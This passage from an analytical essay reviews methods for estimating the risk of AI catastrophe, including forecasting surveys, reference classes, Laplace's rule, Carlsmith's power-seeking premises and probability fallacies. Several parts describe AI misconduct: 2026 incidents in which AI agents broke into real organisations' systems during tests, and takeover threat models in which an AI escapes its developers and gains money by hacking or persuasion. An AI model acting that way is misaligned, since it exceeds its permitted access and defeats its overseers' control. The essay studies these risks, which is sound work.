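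The answer format can also affect estimates. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who divide probability among categories tend towards equal shares. Saeri and colleagues used five levels of harm, so an equal share for catastrophe would be 20%, and the format may have raised some estimates. Anyone who answered in whole percentage points couldn't express a probability between 0% and 1%. For very small risks, people can answer in odds or choose an order of magnitude. However, members of the public gave far lower estimates when the institute switched them from percentages to odds and showed them examples.

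Like the Brier score, the $100 rule above barely penalizes errors between tiny probabilities. A forecaster who answers 0.001% when the other team's median is 0.1% loses only about one cent. A rule that deducted a fixed amount for each order of magnitude between the answer and the median would give forecasters a reason to think about the difference.

### A study of AI and biological risk

In a 2025 study, described in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This question is much more specific than those in most surveys of AI risk. Participants first answered without conditions, then under 13 scenarios about what large language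 models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could do by early 2026. They also estimated how much safeguards would help.

| Assumption | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards included measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

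Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional estimates were sound, this finding should have raised their forecasts from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which the median was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute's description doesn't present them as the same panel, so the survey doesn't directly test the earlier estimates. But it gives some reason to doubt that people's conditional forecasts show how they would respond if the condition were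 met.

The respondents also predicted the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

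Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents answered again, having seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Their median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their estimates also became more similar, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the trial results rather than to seeing each other's forecasts. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, they gave a median of 0.7%.

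Experts and generalist forecasters gave similar answers in the 2025 study, but their counterparts in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight on the risk of extinction from AI. The 2025 study's biological subject alone doesn't explain the agreement, because superforecasters in the tournament also generally gave lower biological risks than biorisk experts did, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

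The question's framing probably helped. The deadline was only a few years away, and epidemics with 100,000 deaths are common enough for people to have some idea of how they happen. The scenarios also specified AI's abilities, so people didn't have to agree about those. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have to judge how capable AI will become over many decades, what goals it might have and whether humanity could stop it.

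Individual estimates can differ widely even when medians are similar. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

### When nobody has the necessary knowledge

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used expert elicitation but objects to some uses of it. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he argues that on some topics no expert has the knowledge needed to make predictions. Eliciting estimates carefully on those topics may only make guesses look more reliable than they are. He also warns that experts are often overconfident, and that elicitation is not a cheap or easy substitute for research. He thinks people should use it only after drawing on the best available research, and only if that research will still leave them knowing too little to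 make a timely decision.

AI catastrophe seems to meet the condition about timing, because governments and companies are already making decisions that could affect the risk. It is less clear that anyone has the knowledge to predict it. A volcanologist can study many eruptions, but no AI researcher has seen a machine try to take control of the world or how governments would respond. Knowing how a model works helps answer only part of the question.

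Experts can be wrong even about questions close to their field. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, virologists predicted that 30% of novices would complete the laboratory tasks using only the internet, and that 40% would using AI. Superforecasters' median predictions of 8% and 16% were much closer to the results, although the groups were small enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

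Without expert estimates, whoever makes the decision will rely on their own untested opinion. Morgan's objection is strongest where research could replace the guesswork. For example, the median forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, but an eight-week trial found no sign that it helped. Repeating the trial would show whether newer models help more.

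## Can past events supply a starting probability?

Forecasters can rely less on intuition if they start from how often similar events have happened. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the "outside view" and argued that it is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of a case. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments tend to begin with a past frequency and then adjust it. It is hard to say which past events are similar to an AI catastrophe.

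### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency. Every case belongs to many reference classes, and their frequencies can be very different. The Victorian logician John Venn gave the example of a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. His chance of living to 61 looks good if the class is 50-year-old Englishmen and poor if it is people with consumption. Adding more facts about him makes the class a closer match but leaves fewer people in it, until he is the only member.

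Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which past events to count the reference class problem. It affects people who define probability as a frequency, and Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations either face a version of it or give no guidance about what to believe. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which past events should guide their estimate for an AI catastrophe. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case.

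The sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study in effect chose different reference classes. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think no suitable class exists.

### Laplace's rule

An AI catastrophe has never happened, so its past frequency is zero, but a short record without one doesn't make it impossible. A rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a probability above zero from such a record. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability p of a catastrophe, and assumes at the outset that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

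A year passes without the event with probability 1 − p. Averaged over all values of p, the chance of n uneventful years in a row is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m uneventful years is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years will be uneventful, given that the first n were. Subtracting that from 1 gives Laplace's rule for a run without events:

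chance of at least one event in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Open Philanthropy dates the start of AI research to a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. There are 74 years left until 2100. The rule therefore gives a 74/145, or 51%, chance of an AI catastrophe by then. But humans have existed for about 200,000 years without going extinct, and with that record the chance of extinction by 2100 is 74/200,075, or 0.04%. Other starting dates give still other answers:

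| Start of the record | Years without the event | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 94% |
| Start of AI research | 70 | 51% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.004% |

None of these is an estimate of AI risk. The 51% comes mostly from Laplace's opening assumption, which implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year of AI research and a 99% chance within the first century. Nobody in 1956 had reason to believe that, and 70 years without a catastrophe are too few to correct it. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. The rule also assumes a constant annual risk, although the AI programs of the 1960s were not capable of killing a tenth of humanity.

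The 0.04% figure has the opposite fault. Advanced AI didn't exist for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so humanity's survival through them is no evidence that advanced AI is safe.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to make the starting assumption less arbitrary. His question was when artificial general intelligence would arrive, which he defined as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He replaced Laplace's assumption with four inputs:

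- the probability of success in the first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate
- the date when the trials begin
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power

If each trial is a year, the number of virtual successes is one and the first-trial probability is 1 in F, the formula becomes

chance in the next m years = m ÷ (F + n + m − 1)

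Laplace's rule is the special case in which F is 2. Davidson chose more believable values using common sense and the history of other technologies. According to Open Philanthropy, he also sometimes ruled out inputs because they led to unreasonable results. His central estimate was an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18%.

The same formula can be applied to AI catastrophe, but the result depends almost entirely on F. After 70 uneventful years, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 17% if F is 300, 6.5% if it is 1,000 and 0.73% if it is 10,000. The last figure would be 0.73% even without the 70 years. To choose F, Davidson could look at how long other ambitious technologies took to arrive. There is no comparable record of technologies killing a tenth of humanity, so people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about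 F.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", and called the approach useless. Calling it useless goes too far for Davidson's own question, since the method at least makes explicit the assumptions that are implicit in Laplace's rule. The objection is stronger for catastrophe, because there was no particular year in which AI first became capable of causing one.

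### Four candidate classes

Instead of counting years, forecasters can look for past events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Four classes come up often, and each can give very different numbers depending on which cases it includes:

| Class | Cases included | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction of humanity | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | Below 0.09% by 2100 |
| | 2 million years of *Homo* | Below 0.009% by 2100 |
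| Species displaced by more capable ones | Large animals after humans arrived | 50% |
| | The same, averaged over great apes | 6.25% |
| | The same, averaged over primates | 0.11% |
| Disasters from new technologies | About 7 threatening inventions | 6.3% |
| | About 81 threatening inventions | 0.6% |
| Past predictions of doom | 10 failed predictions | 8.3% |
| | 1,000 failed predictions | 0.1% |

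*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how high the risk of natural extinction could be without making humanity's survival so far very unlikely. If the annual rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans would have had a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years at an annual rate of 1 in 87,000, and a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000. The true rate is therefore likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the 2-million-year record of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

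This class concerns the right outcome, human extinction, and it suggests that humans are hard to wipe out. But it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that our survival so far offers no similar guarantee against dangers our ancestors didn't face, and they list artificial general intelligence as a possible future example. The limit may be too low even for natural hazards. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limit doesn't account for how those hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

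**Displaced species.** In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected many reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI and gave this one the most weight. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. Averaging the extinction rate over all eight gives 6.25%, and averaging it over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. To use this class, a forecaster has to decide whether advanced AI would be more like humans or a typical ape.

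The starting probability also depends on which victims the forecaster counts. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900, equal to only about 2% of the 29,400 species it evaluated.

The class is relevant because many arguments about AI risk apply to any intelligent agent. If such agents tend to seek resources and protect themselves, clever animals should do so too. However, humans drove other species to extinction partly by hunting them and spreading disease, and AI might do neither. People also have a chance to design AI and test it first, whereas mammoths had no such influence over humans.

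The extinctions caused by humans also happened slowly. If AI caused extinctions at the same pace, there would be almost none in its first 50 years. But if its pace depended on how much computation it performed, it might do as much damage in 50 years as early humans did in tens of thousands. Freitas-Groff gives the two possibilities equal weight.

**New technologies.** AI is an invention, so past inventions may seem the most natural reference class. Freitas-Groff counted inventions that people could plausibly have feared would end humanity. His results imply about 81 on one definition and about 7 on another, and none caused extinction. He used a relative of Laplace's rule that, after n inventions without extinction, gives the next one a probability of 1 ÷ (2n + 2) of causing it, roughly half of Laplace's own answer. Surviving seven inventions is weak evidence of safety. Even if each had carried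 a nearly 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all.

None of those inventions could make its own plans, which is the main reason people fear AI more. Scientists could also test some of the earlier fears against nature. Before physicists switched on a large particle collider in New York State, published estimates of the chance that it would destroy the Earth ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. Cosmic rays regularly collide at much higher energies without destroying the Earth. That was some reassurance, but nature provides no similar evidence about advanced AI.

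**Predictions of doom.** People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't happened. These predictions are a relevant reference class because the case for AI extinction also rests mostly on argument. But the number of failures depends on whether we count religious prophecies as well as scientific warnings, and a prophecy based on scripture has little in common with an argument about software except its conclusion. The record also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. Some warnings of smaller disasters have been right, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19.

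A narrower version includes only threats that scientists have analysed, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. In Freitas-Groff's collection, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from any of these over 50 years is 0.056%, and the weighted average is about 0.005%. These figures may be too low for AI, since a system that pursues goals could hunt down survivors, unlike an asteroid. They may also be too high, because scientists have better evidence that an asteroid could kill everyone than that AI could.

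### Does survival prove anything?

Observers can only look back on a history in which their own species survived. Even if 99 out of 100 intelligent species died out young, members of the surviving one would find no extinction of their species in the past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this can make people underestimate the risk of extinction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the bias is possible but think it is small. In their model, early humans had to pass another step, such as inventing language or writing, before they could study their own past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached this step would mostly be the ones that reached it early. At an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a typical species of observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history, even if the step normally took a million. Humans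 look back on 200,000 years, so their extinction rate was probably much lower. The bias raises the upper limit on that rate only from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000.

The reply fails if the step always takes about 200,000 years. Every species of observers would have a survival record at least that long, whatever the risk, so the record would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because human development has been so uneven. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limit is also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which people could have observed whether those rates were high or low.

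Some philosophers doubt that there is a bias at all. In an example by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, humanity's survival may be good evidence that the danger was low, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. Teruji Thomas argued against the claim that the historical record is biased in a 2024 paper, "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow".

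The dispute makes little difference to estimates of AI risk. Even if the true limit on natural extinction were twice as high, it would still be far below most estimates for AI. The bias also hardly affects the record of AI catastrophes, as opposed to extinctions, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to remember it. However, the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't show how to interpret the 80 years since the invention of nuclear weapons. They concern how long observers take to appear, and observers already existed by 1945.

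### From small harms to large ones

Large disasters are rare, but their probability can sometimes be estimated by extrapolating from smaller, more common ones of the same kind. This method works best for physical hazards that don't change much, and even there it leaves a lot of uncertainty. The forecasting group Samotsvety compared ways to estimate the chance of a solar storm as large as the 1859 storm, the most powerful on record. Extrapolating from smaller storms gave 0.7% a decade, a longer historical record gave 6.4%, and Laplace's rule gave 11.3%. The forecasters were even less sure how likely such a storm would be to kill a million people, and considered probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

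The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried the method on terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, which means that attacks became rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending that pattern to a death toll equal to the whole human population gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years.

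titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to continue for another seven. The exponent that sets its slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Estimates based on past wars have a similar problem, even though they require much less extrapolation. Two wars in roughly the past century each killed at least 10 million people. A war that killed 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, would be 80 times as deadly. Such a war should happen about once every 400 years if wars become a third as common with each tenfold increase in deaths, but about once every 4,000 years if they become a tenth as common. Two wars are too few to show which rate of decline is right.

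New technology can also make the old pattern irrelevant. A statistician in 1940 could have fitted a line to centuries of wars, but all of them were fought without nuclear weapons. Five years later, a single bomb could destroy a city. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, though other researchers expect less severe effects. Nuclear weapons may also have made large wars less likely by deterring the countries that own them. The statistician could not have estimated the strength of either effect from the earlier wars.

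AI incidents offer hardly any pattern to extend. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the deaths in a public database of AI incidents. Bell-shaped curves gave a practically zero chance of an incident that kills everyone. A power law gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.8% by 2100. No curve passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he gives the results little credence. Even a good fit would describe the systems that caused those deaths, while people who expect a catastrophe are worried about much more capable ones.

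### What the incidents of 2026 can add

In several AI incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. These incidents don't extend the line either, because a break-in can't be placed on a scale of deaths.

It is also unclear how to turn these incidents into a frequency, because one could divide their number by the number of AI companies, models or tests. In the data Freitas-Groff used, which predate these incidents, about 0.03% of all AI companies had been involved in a critical incident, compared with 11% of the major ones. The count also depends on how hard companies look for such behaviour and whether they disclose it.

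The incidents are more useful as evidence of how real AI systems behave, which many sceptics in the 2023 study had wanted to see. Suppose someone thinks break-ins like these were 90% likely by now if AI is heading for catastrophe and 30% likely if it isn't. The incidents should then triple their odds of catastrophe, which would raise a 1% credence to about 3%. A second similar incident should count for less, because it probably has the same causes as the first. How quickly people noticed and stopped the agents is also evidence, and it could lower the estimate.

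### Using several classes together

No reference class fits AI well, so a forecaster can use several and weight each by how good a guide it seems. Freitas-Groff got probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. Part of that range comes from the choice between arithmetic and geometric averages.

A simple weighted average can depend mostly on a class that the forecaster considers unlikely to be right. For example, someone might give a weight of 50% to the threats that scientists have analysed, 40% to the longer list of inventions and 10% to the great apes:

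(0.5 × 0.005%) + (0.4 × 0.6%) + (0.1 × 6.25%) = 0.87%

The great-ape comparison has a tenth of the weight but contributes almost three quarters of the average. If its weight fell to 1% and the analysed threats took up the difference, the average would be about 0.3%. People who disagree about the average should therefore spend more time on whether AI is really like a new intelligent species than on whether the asteroid figure is exactly right.

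Critics call this sort of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep choosing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. He recommends starting with the result and multiplying the odds to adjust for evidence about AI itself.

The size of the adjustment should depend on what the class leaves out. AI's ability to pursue goals is a good reason to raise an estimate based on past inventions, since none of them had it. Raising an estimate based on humans and mammoths for the same reason would count that ability twice, because humans already pursue goals.

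A persuasive argument that a technology will cause disaster is also weaker evidence than it seems if people can make persuasive arguments about harmless technologies too. If people could make such an argument about nine in ten catastrophic technologies and one in five harmless ones, hearing one would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 4.5, raising a probability of 0.87% to about 3.8%. To get from 0.87% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 114 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and should be able to say what that evidence is. Someone who starts from Laplace's 51% and ends at 1% should be able to identify evidence about as strong against catastrophe.

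## Does splitting a scenario into steps give a better estimate?

Past frequencies leave out most of what people know about AI itself. Forecasters can use more of that knowledge by dividing a route to catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying these together. This also helps people who disagree find which step they disagree about. But small errors at each step can produce a large error in the final estimate.

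### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. It covers one kind of existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. The systems he has in mind make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

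He divides the scenario into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
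| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. For example, the 65% for a trillion dollars of damage applies only to a future in which people have strong reasons to build these systems and safe versions are much harder to make. Carlsmith expects some developers to take the risk in that situation, and others to follow to avoid falling behind. He doesn't go above 65% because he also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. He gives only 40% to the next step, the end of human control, because it is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

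Carlsmith calls his 5% "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small increases in each premise could account for the change. The product would double if the first five rose from 65% to 75%, 80% to 92%, 40% to 46%, 65% to 75%, and 40% to 46%.

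### Where his reviewers disagreed

Twelve people who reviewed the argument gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. Good Judgment, a company that runs a panel of superforecasters, later asked its forecasters to assess the same premises. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The table compares his figures with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 and with those of two reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad:

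| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
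| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's step probabilities gives a result about 230,000 times Thorstad's, and two steps account for most of the gap. Thorstad thought it very unlikely that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and very unlikely that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until humans permanently lost power. He was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that the relevant AI systems would be possible by 2070, so agreeing on the pace of AI would not bring their estimates closer.

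The superforecasters also gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises, but they were much more optimistic about what would happen once people had built dangerous systems. Their 40% for the last premise reflects a different kind of disagreement, because whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what makes a future good. Carlsmith sees this as largely a question of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 0.5% chance that humanity permanently loses power.

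The last two rows of the table don't always match. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. In an earlier round, before they had seen each other's answers, the medians multiplied to about 0.9%, but the median overall estimate was 0.3%. Multiplying medians can mislead because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

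Individuals were inconsistent too. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, though he put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but that person's overall estimate was 15%. Anyone who finds such a gap in their own answers has to decide whether to trust the steps or the overall estimate, or whether the overall estimate included other routes to catastrophe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

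Kokotajlo and other reviewers suspected that the six-step structure makes the risk look too small. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the problem with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

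The original 2% may have been reasonable. Silver was probably wrong to keep the later stages at 50%, since a candidate who had passed four stages would have to be stronger than he had assumed.

The same mistake can greatly reduce an estimate of AI risk. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards all fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But suppose all four safeguards depend on how well governments and companies manage AI. There is a 50% chance that they manage it badly, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. If they manage it well, each has a 10% chance. Any one safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all four fail is

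(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) = 0.328, or about 33%

A forecaster can get the right answer by multiplying, as long as they raise each estimate to account for the earlier failures. The correct figures, 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, multiply to 33%. But people tend not to raise their later figures enough when they only imagine the earlier failures. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Jeff Kaufman in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, makes this point about Silver, who certainly knew the rule.

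People are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 99% chance, the whole scenario has a 90% chance. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step would put it at 35% at most, and someone who never goes above 80% would put it at 11% at most. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

Leaving out alternative routes has a similar effect. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of escaping its developers' control and, if it escapes, a 30% chance of getting the money it needs by hacking banks. The chance of both is 6%. If it could also get the money by persuading people to send it, with a separate 40% chance of success, its chance of getting the money in at least one way is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. The chance that it escapes and gets the money then rises to about 12%.

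Carlsmith accepts much of this criticism. He says the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two to allow for that. He also tried a version with only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

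Yudkowsky's advice never to use this method goes too far, because an estimate made in one go can also be biased and may not show how many things have to happen. The method also does not always give a low number, since Kokotajlo's answers to the same six questions multiply to 44%.

### Adding up too many routes

A long list of ways for things to go wrong can cause the opposite error, as a forum user called TFD describes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If only one of many events has to happen, slightly overestimating each can make the total far too high. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one is about 10%. Someone who gives each route 5%, which still sounds low, would put the total at 64%. People tend to raise their estimates when they see a list of causes, which makes this error more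 likely.

Adding up the probabilities of different routes can also overstate the risk if the routes share a step. Suppose someone lists ten ways a rogue AI could kill most of humanity and gives each a 5% chance, for a total of 50%. If every route requires the AI to escape its developers' control first, and that has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one route succeeds can't be higher than 10%, no matter how many are listed.

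TFD notes that people rarely add up the routes explicitly. More often they just call the case for disaster "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough. Nate Soares, who gave Carlsmith's scenario a probability above 77%, argues this way in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the leading organisations have to tell real solutions from fake ones and keep their technology from leaking. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

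The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that asking how a catastrophe could happen leads to lower risk estimates than asking how the world could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Soares's list can mislead in the same way as Silver's. If survival requires 12 things and each has an 80% chance, multiplying gives a 7% chance of survival. But a world competent enough to do some of them would probably do the others too. If there is a 30% chance that the world is competent enough to do all 12, the chance of survival is at least 30%. Soares concedes that the conditions are correlated and that this makes survival more likely than the product suggests. He remains pessimistic because he thinks governments handled COVID-19 badly and doubts that they will do better with AI.

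In a comment on the essay, titotal objected that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. That is one of the steps the superforecasters doubted most.

### How uncertainty spreads through a product

Forecasters are often unsure about every step, and giving each step a single number hides that uncertainty. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed how much this can matter. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see no sign of any.

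"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which a star has a civilisation only if nine conditions hold. The probability of each condition could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Multiplying the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance. With 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations, so an empty galaxy seems practically impossible. But if a computer draws a new random value for each condition in each simulated galaxy, about 21% of the galaxies are empty, because a few low values are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

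A smaller example shows what happens to a risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. Each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and both values are equally likely. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as multiplying three probabilities of 50%, so uncertainty about the steps hasn't changed the mean. The median is only 4.5%, halfway between 0.9% and 8.1%. The risk is below 9% in seven of the eight combinations, and most of the mean comes from the eighth, where the risk is much higher.

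Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied this approach to a version of Carlsmith's argument. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. They estimated the risk of catastrophe at any future time, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Their average estimates for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2%.

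Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives a lot of weight to very low values. Bates puts the ordinary mean at perhaps 15%. In theory it should be close to 18.7%, because when answers are picked independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages.

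The simulation therefore doesn't show that people who said 18.7% had miscalculated. The ordinary mean is the fair price for a bet. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. About 50 of 200 such cases would end in catastrophe, so the overall probability is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, and someone who sold bets at that price would lose money. Bates recommends paying more attention to the whole distribution than to any average, and considers even 1.6% uncomfortably high.

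The result also depends on the steps being independent, as Bates acknowledges. Suppose that all three steps in the example have a probability of 10% in half of the worlds and 90% in the other half. The risk is then 0.1% in the first half and 72.9% in the second, so the mean rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. The share of worlds with a risk below 9% falls from seven eighths to a half.

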